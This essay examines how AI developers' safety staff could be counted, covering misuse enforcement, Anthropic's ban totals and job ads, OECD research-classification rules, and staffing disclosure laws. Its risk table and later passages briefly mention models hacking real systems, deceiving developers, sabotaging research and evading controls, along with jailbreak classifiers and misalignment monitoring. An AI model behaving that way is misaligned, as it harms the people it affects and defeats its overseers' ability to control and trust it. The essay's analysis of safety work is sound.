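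Developers use many of the same systems to prevent ordinary abuse and catastrophic misuse. An analyst who opens a flagged account can't know beforehand whether it belongs to a student, a fraudster or someone more dangerous, and a team that worked only on biological threats would get very little practice. But time spent on fake accounts still takes time away from work on weapons, so the shared systems don't justify counting every hour as work on catastrophic risk.

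The other reply is that a harm can matter without being catastrophic. The shooting in Tumbler Ridge killed eight people, far below Anthropic's threshold for catastrophic harm. Someone who thinks OpenAI should have called the police is criticising its safety in the ordinary sense, and will want to know about the staff who handle such cases.

### What does "AI safety" cover?

Part of this disagreement is about the meaning of "safety", which company leaders tend to use broadly. Amodei includes both methods for shaping a model's behaviour and safeguards against its misuse in Anthropic's contribution to safety. Kolter included investigators when he listed OpenAI's safety teams in court. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, puts protection against misuse and misalignment under a single heading once a model is available to the public.

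The field of trust and safety also focuses on harm to people, whatever its cause or scale. A scam is as clearly a safety problem as an attack on a power grid under the harm-based definition that the Atlantic Council quotes.

People who worry mainly about extremely capable future systems often define safety work more narrowly. The *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, for example, left out people who enforce usage policies. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind are somewhere in between, since they treat misuse as one of the main subjects of AGI safety but focus on severe harm.

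In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, shows why someone might care about the difference. He grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice, apart from their economic and social effects. But he rejects the idea that good operations and moderate caution will also be enough for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and he considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for that. He also separates the two kinds of concern in law, where he sees room for federal rules to override state ones on what he calls ordinary regulatory questions, such as deepfakes and child safety, but not on the regulation of frontier AI.

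Child safety is central to trust and safety, so a total that includes the people who work on it would be of little use to Mowshowitz in judging the danger that worries him most, though it would be quite useful to a parent. Both are using the word "safety" correctly, but they need different numbers.

Anthropic and OpenAI both treat AI help with biological weapons as a possible catastrophe, and most of the people who build and test defences against it are not alignment researchers. The narrower usage, which counts only staff working on catastrophic risk, would therefore give too low a total if it excluded all misuse work.

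The table lists the main risks and the kinds of work that reduce them. The ratings are judgements based on the evidence above, not measurements.

| Risk | Enforcement operations | Safeguards research and engineering | Alignment research | Other work that matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scams and spam | High: close accounts and trace networks | High: flag abuse at scale | Low | Clear usage policies |
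| Cyberattacks by users | Medium to high, often after some damage | High if the classifiers are good | Some: models keep to their developer's limits | Repairing flaws in the systems under attack |
| Users seeking help with biological or chemical weapons | Medium: vet trusted users and investigate | High if the classifiers are good | Some: models keep to their developer's limits | Protecting model weights |
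| A model hacking real systems during a task | Very low: no account to ban | Medium: block recognisable attacks | High in principle, incomplete so far | Isolating test systems |
| A model deceiving its developer or sabotaging research | Very low | Low to medium: monitor the model's actions | High in principle, incomplete so far | Limiting what the model can reach |
| Misuse of stolen or distilled copies | Medium before copying, none after | Medium before copying, little after | Low | Protecting model weights |
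| Misuse of openly released models | Very low | Low: test before release | Low: others can retrain the model | Deciding whether to release |

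## How much enforcement protects the public, and how much protects the company?

Some enforcement protects the public and some mainly protects the developer, but no AI developer appears to have published the proportions. When Anthropic bans someone who uses Claude to blackmail teenagers, it protects the teenagers, while banning a rival that trains a cheaper chatbot on Claude's answers mainly benefits Anthropic. Anthropic counts both bans in the same published total, and its Safeguards team is responsible for both. A reader could accept that preventing misuse is safety work and still not want to count the people who work on banning Anthropic's competitors.

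### Who benefits from a ban

Enforcement against child exploitation, trafficking and weapons is easy to classify as protecting the public, because the people it protects usually have no connection with the developer. The same is true of much of the hacking and surveillance that Anthropic's investigators find. The Next Web described two such cases from the company's September 2026 report on misuse. In one, a single subscriber used Claude to do the engineering work for a surveillance platform called Lakana 360. In the other, two people in Hunan, China, whom Anthropic described as undergraduates, ran swarms of AI agents against about fifty organisations. They retrieved a Southeast Asian government agency's records on citizens, who had far more to lose than Anthropic did.

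Payment fraud mostly hurts the company. Someone who pays with a stolen card uses expensive computing power, and Anthropic may have to refund the money when the card's owner disputes the charge. The owner is harmed too, but would have been wherever the thief used the card.

Bans for using Claude from an unsupported region are more mixed. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* cites national security as the reason the company refuses to sell access in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. A student in Shanghai who gets round the restriction to check English homework breaks the same rule as a military contractor, but banning the student makes nobody safer.

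These bans also keep the company out of legal trouble. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) summarises the China-related risks in Anthropic's share prospectus. The company warns there that failing to keep foreign state actors away from its technology could lead to regulatory action and lost business. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department put worldwide export restrictions on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended all customers' access until the department lifted the restrictions. The company also admits that its measures for complying with export rules have not always worked.

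Distillation is the hardest to classify. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and improve their own models (The Hacker News, *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries*, 2026). Zhou reports that Anthropic tells investors copying could help competitors launch cheaper products. Anthropic also tells them that copies could have Claude's abilities without its safety controls, which it says raises national security concerns.

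Anthropic has an obvious interest in stressing the security concerns, and most customers benefit from a cheaper rival. But a copy without safeguards that is good at hacking would endanger people who aren't Anthropic customers. How much the public gains from a ban probably depends on what the rival was copying. Answers about spreadsheets are commercially valuable but harmless, while answers about finding software flaws could be both valuable and dangerous.

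Kimmins (2026) reported in *AI Giant Bans Users Who Bully Its Chatbot* that Anthropic's latest usage policy targets people who repeatedly abuse Claude itself. It isn't obvious that such a ban protects the public, or that it does much to protect the company.

The table sorts enforcement by who seems to benefit most. Other people could reasonably move some of the rows.

| Enforcement against | Mainly protects | May also protect |
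|---|---|---|
| Child exploitation, trafficking and sextortion | Victims | The company, from lawsuits and scandal |
| Help with weapons | The public | The company, from lawsuits and scandal |
| Hacking and surveillance | The people and organisations targeted | National security |
| Payment fraud | The company | Cardholders |
| Use from unsupported regions | The company, from legal trouble | National security, in some cases |
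| Training rival models | The company | National security, and the public if copies lack safeguards |
| Repeated abuse of Claude | Unclear | Unclear |

### What Anthropic hires people to do

Anthropic's job advertisements confirm that its Safeguards staff protect both the public and the company. *Safeguards Analyst, Human Exploitation & Abuse* describes a job detecting and limiting the use of Anthropic's products for trafficking, sextortion, image-based sexual abuse, bullying and harassment. The analyst reviews flagged content, investigates suspected exploitation, and builds relationships with hotlines and charities so that serious cases can reach people outside the company who can help. A similar role, *Safeguards Analyst, User Well-being*, starts with child safety.

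Another Safeguards job at Anthropic focuses on competitors. The *Safeguards Enforcement Lead, Frontier Abuse Enforcement*, in a listing reposted by the careers site Teal, would pursue "actors who misuse Anthropic's models to train competing AI systems". This person would gather evidence, work with the company's lawyers on breaches of its terms and intellectual property, and prepare cases for formal action. Anthropic lists a background in competitive intelligence as a preferred qualification.

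A third kind of job is closer to fraud prevention at a bank. Anthropic's *Safeguards Account Abuse Lead* (2025), which appeared on an investor's job board, is for a manager who will prevent financial abuse and "ensure sustainable growth through effective abuse prevention strategies". The duties include complying with payment requirements and designing the appeals process. Appeals mostly benefit users whom Anthropic has banned by mistake, so even this job doesn't serve only the company.

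The job titles don't help sort these four roles, because they all begin with "Safeguards". The introductions don't help much either, because Anthropic tells applicants that "safety is core to our mission" in both the advertisement about trafficking and the one about competitors.

Four advertisements can't show how the team divides its time. The account-abuse lead would manage a team of analysts, while the exploitation analyst may work on the problem almost alone. The company may also have filled a dozen child-safety jobs before it advertised for someone to work on distillation.

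### What the ban totals count

Anthropic's ban totals combine all these kinds of enforcement, and Anthropic has changed how it describes the totals. For the second half of 2024 and the first half of 2025, it wrote that it may act when it learns that a user has "violated our Usage Policy". From the second half of 2025 on, the description also names the consumer and commercial terms of service and the Supported Region Policy, which limits where people may use Claude.

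Anthropic doesn't say whether it started counting more kinds of bans or just described more accurately what it had been counting all along. A broader count could explain some of the rise from 690,000 bans to 1.45 million when the wording changed. Even the earlier totals may have included bans that mainly protected the company, since Anthropic treats training rival models as a breach of its usage policies as well as its terms.

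The new wording doesn't explain the much larger jump to 11.4 million in the first half of 2026, because the description was the same in both periods. Anthropic doesn't explain the jump. The company's expansion of its systems for finding violations and restricting customers can't account for it either, because EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) dates that expansion to August and September, after the period had ended.

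The distillation campaigns that Anthropic has described are also too small to explain the ten million extra bans. The largest network of fake accounts it mentions had more than 20,000 at once, and it would take about 500 networks of that size to produce that many bans. There may be many networks that Anthropic hasn't described, and ordinary spammers open fake accounts too, but the published figures don't show how many bans involved undescribed networks or spammers.

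Whatever caused the jump, 11.4 million is not a count of dangerous people. Three companies were behind the 24,000 accounts in the distillation case. Anthropic says that when it bans one account in such a network, another takes its place. A single persistent offender can therefore add thousands to the total, while the subscriber who built a surveillance platform would add one.

Some of the gravest cases, such as those involving child safety, may make up a very small part of all bans. As a rough estimate, if each of Anthropic's 15,079 child-safety reports in the first half of 2026 had led to a separate ban, those bans would have been about 0.13% of the total. The true share could be higher because some child-safety bans may not lead to a report, but it would have to be many times higher to make much difference to the total. The share of bans is also a poor measure of how much time staff spend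 on child safety, because difficult cases take far longer than automatic bans.

### Are enforcement staff just a cost of having customers?

A critic might argue that none of these people should count, even those who investigate trafficking, because enforcement staff are a cost of having customers, like security guards in a shop. A company with more users needs more of them, and the law requires some of the work. Their number would then depend on the company's size and its lawyers' advice, not on how much it cares about safety. A developer that kept its models to itself would need hardly any account reviewers, but it would still need alignment researchers.

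Some evidence suggests that enforcement grows with the size of the business. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Revenue therefore grew 14-fold, while bans grew about 17-fold. Anthropic issued roughly 600 bans per million dollars of revenue in the first period and 700 in the second.

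But the two didn't always rise together. Bans fell by more than a third between late 2024 and early 2025, when the company was presumably growing, and most of the later rise came in a single half-year. Revenue is an imperfect measure of usage, since one large business can pay more than thousands of subscribers. Bans also don't reliably indicate staff numbers, so the evidence for the critic's claim about headcount is weak.

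Legal duties explain part of the work. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires Anthropic to report on some of its content moderation, and the child-safety role calls for experience with changing rules on subjects such as age verification. But the trafficking analyst would begin by "standing up" detection and review in that area, which suggests that Anthropic largely lacked them even though it already had millions of users. Usage and law may have created the need, but Anthropic still had to decide to hire for it.

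Enforcement staffing doesn't rise automatically with the number of customers. Critics who compared Facebook's moderators with its users accused the company of not hiring enough moderators as it grew. A large enforcement team is poor evidence that a company is unusually concerned about safety, but it can still be evidence that the company is doing a necessary job, and a very small team could be a warning sign.

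### Does the motive matter?

The usual reply is that a selfish motive doesn't cancel a benefit. If an analyst stops a trafficker, the victims are equally safe whether Anthropic hired the analyst out of concern for them or fear of a lawsuit. Excluding work because it also benefits the company would wrongly rule out alignment research too, since a model that follows its developer's intentions is easier to sell.

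The reply is convincing only for work that benefits the public, and the ban on the Shanghai student didn't.

Motives may also help predict what a company will do when safety costs it money. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) puts Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 at $33.2 billion, so the rule-breaking customers brought in roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion before the company limited or ended their access.

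Anthropic expects that stricter enforcement may reduce its revenue, which is some evidence that it enforces its rules even when that loses money. But if many of the affected customers were distilling Claude, as some outside experts believe, cutting them off could protect much larger sales later. A better test would be how the company treats a profitable customer who harms other people but not Anthropic's business. The filing doesn't identify the customers, so readers can't tell from it how Anthropic treated any such case.

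### Recording what the work is for

A developer can count its staff by the kind of violation they work on without determining anyone's motives, much as police record burglaries separately from parking offences.

Suppose a developer has 100 full-time-equivalent enforcement staff. Twenty-five work on child safety and other exploitation, 15 on weapons, hacking and surveillance, 35 on payment fraud and fake accounts, 10 on unsupported regions, and 15 on rivals that copy its models. A reader interested only in direct protection of the public would count the first two groups, or 40 staff. A reader who accepts the national security argument for the last two groups could use the same figures and count 65.

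Some cases belong in more than one category. The students in Hunan were hacking other organisations from a country where Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude, so Anthropic could have banned them for either reason. If it recorded the case under its region policy, an attack on about fifty organisations would look like a licensing problem. Recording each case under its most serious violation would avoid that. Work on fake accounts often needs its own category, because software may close an account before anyone learns whether its owner wanted to run a scam, copy the model or get free access.

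Anthropic already breaks down its child-safety reports in this way, but it hasn't done the same for its bans or its staff.

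## How should teams that do both kinds of work be counted?

A developer should count staff by how they spend their time, because many teams both study misuse and police it. Team names and job titles are easier for outsiders to find, but counting by them puts some of these people in the wrong category.

### What team names leave out

After publishing research on misuse classifiers in February 2025, Anthropic introduced a Safeguards Research Team of ten people. They planned to work on jailbreak resistance, automated red-teaming, and monitoring "both for model misuse and misalignment", and to collaborate closely with the wider Safeguards organisation. A reader could count the ten as trust-and-safety staff because of the word "Safeguards" in the team's name, or as alignment researchers because Anthropic announced the team on its alignment science blog.

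Anthropic later advertised jobs in a second research group, Safeguards Labs. According to the job ad, *Research Engineer, Safeguards Labs*, the group is small and has about three researchers for every software engineer. It tests new ways to detect misuse, using past data or part of the live traffic, then passes the ones that work to the teams that run them. It also studies how to train a model to refuse dangerous requests without refusing harmless ones, which is close to alignment research.

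Anthropic's careers page adds to the confusion. It lists *ML/Research Engineer, Safeguards* (2025) under "AI Research & Engineering" and *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Cyber Harm* (2026) under "Safeguards (Trust & Safety)", although the company describes its engineers and enforcement staff as members of a single Safeguards team.

The model policy team that Kolter listed at OpenAI helps decide how models behave, though its name may suggest that it writes rules for users. OpenAI's job advertisement *Model Policy Manager* is for a specialist who decides how models should answer questions about subjects such as pathogens and chemical synthesis. This person sorts requests into detailed categories, which OpenAI uses in training data and tests as well as monitoring.

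A person could use the same expertise on a policy team or an alignment team. Andrea Vallone founded OpenAI's model policy research team and joined Anthropic's alignment science team in January 2026, according to *三大巨头接连翻车，大模型的安全防线怎么总绷不住？* (苗, 2026), a Chinese article on turnover in safety teams. A count by team name could have recorded her move as one fewer policy employee at OpenAI and one more alignment researcher at Anthropic.

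### Safeguards research as a mixed category

Safeguards research is hard to place because readers often confuse whether work is research with which danger it reduces. Either question separates alignment research, which is research against misalignment, from account review, which is operations work against misuse. Safeguards research is research against misuse, so it belongs with alignment research if a reader wants to know how much research a company does, and with account review if the reader wants to know how much it does about harmful users.

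The work that preceded the new team is a good example. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a defence against universal jailbreaks, which work on many different harmful requests. A prototype withstood thousands of hours of attacks by human testers, but it also refused too many harmless requests. An improved version did about as well on artificial tests and increased refusals by 0.38%.

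Constitutional classifiers are mainly meant to stop people from getting help with weapons, but Anthropic files the work under "Alignment" on its website. The researchers, quoted in *Constitutional Classifiers*, Willison's (2025) blog post about the paper, write a "constitution" that lists allowed and forbidden kinds of content, then train the classifiers on artificial examples generated from it. They can change the list and repeat the process to deal with a new threat, and they mention misalignment as one they could cover this way.

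People's daily work doesn't always separate the categories either. Alignment researchers at OpenAI have used models to search real conversations for signs that ChatGPT had failed users, including cases the users hadn't noticed. An investigator might search the same conversations for scams.

### Four ways to classify a person

Government statisticians have faced a similar problem in counting scientists for more than fifty years. Under the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, their guide to measuring research and development, they classify people by the tasks they perform rather than by job title. For example, a person with the title "researcher" who does a technician's work on a project counts as a technician.

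Counting by team needs only an organisation chart, and an outsider can attempt it with a careers page. Its main flaw is that it treats everyone on a mixed team alike. A company could also game the count by moving teams around. 苗 reports that in 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. OpenAI said it wanted to involve safety staff earlier in decisions about models and launches, which is sensible. But after a similar move, a company that counted by team could report all its account reviewers as research staff, even though none of them had changed jobs.

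**Counting by job title** requires a staff list, or LinkedIn for outsiders. The main source of error is that a title can describe the work badly. Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Safety Evaluations* sounds like a job reviewing accounts, but the listed responsibilities are about testing models before and after launch. Titles are also easy to change, so a company that wanted more researchers on paper could rename jobs without changing the duties. Anthropic appears to have advertised its "ML/Research Engineer, Safeguards" job earlier as "Safeguards Machine Learning Engineer", but the later version also included more research, so this isn't evidence of gaming.

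One method counts people by time spent, in full-time equivalents. The OECD bases these on the hours a person actually spent on research, and nobody can count as more than one. A company needs timesheets or managers' estimates to do this, and outsiders have neither. The main error comes from the estimates, since few people remember accurately what they worked on months earlier. A company could also encourage managers to be generous about what they call research, which would be hard to detect.

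**Teams could be counted by what their work produces.** A new method or finding would count as research, while deciding what to do about an account or keeping a service running would count as operations. The company would need project records as well as published reports, because the reports alone would miss research that failed or that it kept secret. The OECD counts both if the company recorded the results for other researchers to use. The main error is to classify all of a person's work by one product. An investigator who spends one month on a report and eleven on accounts could then count as a full researcher, and a company could inflate its research count by putting every investigator's name on one report.

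### Five people at one developer

A hypothetical developer employs five people to prevent misuse. Four of them, a researcher, an engineer, an analyst and an investigator, belong to a Safeguards department, which the developer counts as operations. The fifth, a policy writer, belongs to a model policy team, which the developer counts as research.

- The researcher, a "research scientist", invents a misuse classifier but spends a fifth of the year helping to fix the live version.
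- The engineer, a "research engineer", keeps the classifier running and spends a fifth of the year testing new methods.
- The analyst, an "enforcement analyst", reviews flagged accounts and spends a tenth of the year labelling conversations for the researcher's experiments.
- The policy writer, a "policy manager", spends 60% of the year on rules that become training data and the rest on guidance for reviewers.
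- The investigator, a "threat investigator", spends 70% of the year on cases and 30% studying new threats and publishing the findings.

The table counts all of the policy writer's work on training data and all of the investigator's work on new threats as research time. Both choices are debatable.

| Person | By team | By job title | By time | By what the work produces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Operations | Research | 0.8 research | Research |
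| Engineer | Operations | Research | 0.2 research | Operations |
| Analyst | Operations | Operations | 0.1 research | Operations |
| Policy writer | Research | Operations | 0.6 research | Arguable |
| Investigator | Operations | Operations | 0.3 research | Arguable |
| **Total in research** | **1** | **2** | **2.0 FTE** | **1 to 3** |

The analyst is the only person all four methods classify in nearly the same way. Counting by team classifies the researcher and the policy writer as doing almost the opposite of their actual work. Counting by title and counting by time both give a total of two, but this is a coincidence, because counting by title assigns the engineer's whole year to research and none of the policy writer's.

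With 500 people in these proportions instead of five, the developer could report anywhere from 100 to 300 researchers, a difference large enough to change its safety share considerably.

#### The researcher and the engineer

For software, the OECD counts creating a more efficient algorithm with new techniques as research, but not routine maintenance and debugging of an existing system. By that standard, the researcher's work on the new classifier is research and most of the engineer's work is operations, even though the classifier would soon be useless without that maintenance.

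The two jobs often overlap. Anthropic wants its Safeguards engineers to be comfortable with everything from exploratory experiments to live systems, and expects them to research automated red-teaming. In another advertisement, it asks an engineer to build abuse-detection systems and report the patterns they reveal to research teams, who can then train models to be more resistant. The recruiting post *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic* invites research scientists to join a team that also builds the classifiers used on conversations with the company's Opus models. To count the two kinds of work separately, a manager at such a company would have to split many people's time.

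#### The analyst

An enforcement analyst's job can require a great deal of expertise without being research. For its cyber analyst job, Anthropic asks for experience with data analysis and knowledge of subjects such as writing exploits or analysing malware. The OECD warns against classifying people by their qualifications, and it does not count routine tests as research even when research staff carry them out.

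Anthropic also expects the analyst to report the classifier's errors to engineers and gaps in the rules to policy staff. These reports can improve the defences, but sending them is a normal part of reviewing accounts. The OECD excludes data collection unless it is an integral part of a research project. By that test, the hypothetical analyst's labels for the researcher's experiments count, but the routine error reports don't.

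#### The policy writer

Policy writing can affect a model more than some research papers do. In Anthropic's classifier method, the list of forbidden content determines the training examples, so a careless rule about chemistry could teach the classifier to block students' homework questions.

Work isn't research just because it influences a model. A policy writer who adds a newly discovered toxin to an existing list improves the training data but produces no new knowledge. Testing whether a different way of sorting biology questions reduces wrongful refusals is much closer to research, even if the policy writer has never written code, because the answer isn't known in advance and other people can use it.

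#### The investigator

The OECD treats a routine autopsy as medical care, but a special investigation of deaths to establish the side effects of a cancer treatment as research. An investigator's work can be divided in much the same way. Working out who runs a dozen scam accounts is operations, while studying many cases to learn how a new type of scam works could be research. One of the OECD's examples of applied research is a study of spammers' methods, motives and business model.

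Publication is a poor way to tell the two kinds of work apart, because a company may publish an account of an ordinary case that makes a good story and keep a real discovery secret so that criminals don't learn from it.

### Rules that two people could apply

The most reliable method combines time with purpose. A company would record how many hours people worked, then classify those hours by what the work was meant to achieve. Two people with the same records could use these rules:

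1. Divide each person's working year into tenths and assign each tenth to a project or a regular duty. Nobody counts for more than one full-time equivalent.
2. Ignore team, title, qualifications and seniority. Apply the same rules to contractors, but list them separately.
3. Leave out general services such as payroll, and work that isn't meant to prevent harm, such as helping customers who have forgotten their passwords.
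4. Count time as research if someone wrote down a question that the company couldn't yet answer before the work began, and recorded the result for others to use. Include the time of people who directly helped that project. Count everything else as operations, including the upkeep of live defences.
5. Label all the time, whether research or operations, as work against misuse, misalignment or both, according to its written purpose. Keep "both" as a separate label so that nobody has to guess at a split or count the same hours twice.

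The rules about time, titles and contractors closely follow the OECD manual, and the test for research is a simplified version of the manual's criteria. The manual has no guidance on the labels for misuse and misalignment, because the OECD wrote it to measure research in general. It excludes routine enforcement from research, but that doesn't mean enforcement isn't safety work.

For the invented developer, two people should agree that the researcher contributed 0.8 of a year to research, the engineer 0.2 and the analyst 0.1, for a total of 1.1. The policy writer and the investigator could add up to 0.9 more, depending on their records. The developer would therefore have 1.1 to 2.0 FTE in research and 3.0 to 3.9 in operations.

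The rules have drawbacks. Someone has to keep the records, and people may resent having to account for their time. A company could also inflate its count by writing a research question for every routine task. But it would then need to record a result for each one, and results the company already knew would be easier to spot than an inflated job title.

### Cases that stay arguable

A policy writer's time is hard to classify when a project mixes new ideas with routine updates. For example, rewriting half the rules on biology might involve one real experiment and a hundred small corrections. Two people reading the same project plan could disagree about what fraction of the writer's year to count as research.

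Investigators sometimes discover a new threat while working on an ordinary case, before anyone has written down a research question. The OECD's comparable category, "feedback" research, excludes ordinary troubleshooting but includes further research if the problem turns out to require it. By analogy, the investigator's time would count from the start of a separate study of the threat. But the investigator may have done most of the thinking by then, and people who reconstruct the start date afterwards may be biased toward the date they would prefer.

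Counting work by its written purpose can also miss some of its benefits. If an engineer builds a classifier to stop criminals from hacking with Claude, the work counts as "misuse" under the rules, although Anthropic's classifiers would also have blocked Claude's own attacks in the incidents the company studied. Relabelling the work afterwards would reflect its benefits better, but it would let companies claim that almost any filter was partly a defence against misalignment.

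Operations work against misalignment is the hardest to classify because developers now also monitor their own models for misalignment, using detection and review similar to those they use on customers. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes this kind of monitoring.

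## What should companies disclose, and what do rules already require?

No law appears to require an AI developer to publish how many people work on each kind of safety. Rules for online platforms come closest, because regulators in Europe and Australia have made social media companies report on their moderation staff. AI laws cover resources and responsibilities but not staff numbers.

### Moderators by language in the EU

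The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's law on online platforms and search engines. Its strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Under Article 42, a very large online platform must report the "human resources" it dedicates to moderating content for the EU, broken down by official language, and describe the moderators' qualifications, training and support. The phrase "human resources" is broad enough to include people who work for contractors.

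X, formerly Twitter, reported 2,294 moderators in its first report, in late 2023. It listed 81 of them for German, 52 for French, only two for Italian and one for Dutch. X said its moderators handled reports from all over the world, so the 2,294 were not a European team. At about the same time, YouTube reported 16,974 moderators and TikTok reported 6,125.

Requiring companies to publish the same breakdown regularly makes changes visible. In May 2024 the European Commission, which enforces these rules, demanded more information from X because X's latest report showed almost 20% fewer moderators than its previous one, and they covered seven EU languages instead of eleven.

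The duty covers only moderation, though. A platform doesn't have to count the engineers who build its classifiers or the staff who write its rules, and it can combine employees and contractors in one figure. If an AI developer reported this way, its figures would include account reviewers but not researchers.

### Is ChatGPT covered?

ChatGPT now falls under the DSA's strictest rules, but probably not under the requirement to report moderation staff by language. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, dated 31 August 2026, classifies ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, and Reddit and the gaming service Roblox as very large online platforms. All three have until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties. Article 42 requires the staffing breakdown only from platforms, so on a plain reading Reddit and Roblox will have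 to provide it and OpenAI won't.

The designation is also narrower than it sounds. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that it rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. Many conversations involve no web search, and the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service". Most of the misuse OpenAI's reviewers deal with, such as a user planning an attack, happens in the chat.

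Staffing figures could still come out indirectly. OpenAI will have to assess the risks of its service, reduce them, and pay for independent audits. The DSA lists changing the resources for content moderation as one way to reduce risk, so OpenAI might cite the size of its review team as evidence that it has done enough. Vetted researchers will also be able to request data to judge whether OpenAI's measures are adequate, and could ask how many people read flagged chats.

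OpenAI might reply that those people have nothing to do with search. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess, but nobody has tested that argument yet.

### Staff by type of job in Australia

Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, has obtained a more useful breakdown than the DSA requires. It can order companies to explain how they meet the government's basic safety expectations, and fine those that fail to answer. In June 2023 it sent X a notice about online hate, with questions about staff before and after Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022. It published the answers in January 2024.

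| X's staff worldwide | October 2022 | May 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trust-and-safety staff, including contractors | 4,062 | 2,849 | −30% |
| Engineers working on trust and safety | 279 | 55 | −80% |
| Moderators employed by X | 107 | 51 | −52% |
| Moderators employed by contractors | 2,613 | 2,305 | −12% |

The first row shows only that X cut its trust-and-safety staff by almost a third. The other rows show that it kept most of its contract moderators, whose share of the total rose from 64% to 81%, but lost four fifths of the engineers who built the moderators' tools. Having fewer moderators slows decisions straight away, while the effects of having too few engineers may not show until abusers change their methods and nobody updates the software.

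The answers also help to interpret X's European report from a few months later. X told the Australian regulator that it had 2,356 moderators of both kinds worldwide, close to the 2,294 in its European report. The European figure therefore seems to include nearly all of X's moderators worldwide.

A notice like this has drawbacks as a model for AI developers. The regulator decides whom to ask and when, so there may be no later figures to compare. The categories also came from social media, and none would fit an alignment researcher. But the regulator's powers extend to some chatbots. In October 2025 it sent notices about child safety to four companies that run AI companions, including the maker of Character.AI.

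### What AI laws require

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Developers can show they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. In the code's safety and security chapter, signatories promise that their management bodies will oversee the allocation of appropriate resources to the people responsible for managing systemic risks. The code lists four kinds of resources: staff, money, access to information, and computing power.

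The code sets no minimum for what counts as "appropriate", and a signatory doesn't have to tell the public how many people it has assigned. The list is still sensible, because a headcount covers only the first of its four items. A team of thirty researchers with few chips for experiments may achieve less than a team of ten with plenty.

The code's systemic risks include loss of control and help with weapons or cyberattacks, so it covers both misalignment and misuse. It mostly doesn't cover everyday scams. A company could therefore comply with the code while leaving most of its account reviewers out of the staffing figures it publishes under this commitment.

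California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. The framework must describe the company's internal governance, but the law doesn't require any staffing figures. Its whistleblower protections include a definition that would be useful for counting staff. The strongest protections go to a "covered employee", meaning someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers must tell these employees about their rights, so a company that complies must already have identified them.

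That definition depends on responsibility, not on job title or team. It would include an alignment researcher who tests whether a model evades its developer's controls and an engineer who builds filters against biological weapons. It would probably exclude an analyst who closes spam accounts. A company could publish the number of its covered employees now, though it might define the group narrowly because the number would be public.

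New York's RAISE Act doesn't require developers to publish staff numbers either. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law, though it gives developers 72 hours to report incidents instead of 15 days. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have made developers designate senior people responsible for compliance. With names like those, readers would know whom to blame, which may be more useful than a headcount in a case like Tumbler Ridge, where accounts differ on who decided against calling the police.

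### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic had another occasion to disclose its staffing, under securities law, when it filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and began trading on 19 November. Under US rules from 2020, a listed company must describe its workforce if the information is material to investors, including the number of employees and any staffing measures it focuses on in running the business. A company that runs its business by a target for safety staff might therefore have to disclose the target, while a company without one can report only its total number of employees.

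*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic has more than 5,000 employees, but doesn't attribute the figure to the prospectus. The number is consistent with the revenue per employee that Fried took from the filing, which was $6.6 million over twelve months. Dividing the $33.2 billion of revenue from the first nine months of 2026 by $6.6 million gives about 5,030 people, and adding revenue from the last quarter of 2025 would raise the result somewhat. At 5,000 employees, including or excluding 50 people changes safety's share of staff by one percentage point.

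Nobody appears to have reported a safety headcount from the filing, or a separate figure for safety or enforcement costs. The filing runs to about 240,000 words, so the lack of reports may reflect what journalists were looking for as much as what the company wrote. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) revised the filing on 17 November, two days before trading began, so anyone quoting a staffing figure would need to check the last version rather than the October one.

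Sorting Anthropic's 5,000 employees into a few kinds of work is no harder than sorting its customers by spending, which the company already does for investors. Fried learned from the filing that nearly 2,000 customers pay Anthropic at least $1 million a year and that 250 pay at least $10 million.

Chakravorti (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that about 69,800 of the prospectus's words are about risks, but objects that these are the risks to shareholders. Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University's Fletcher School, keeps a register of harms that other people have already suffered from AI. The harms he finds missing from the prospectus include the trauma of a Kenyan moderator whose job was to label toxic content. Outsourced workers like that moderator are also the most likely to be missing from a safety total.

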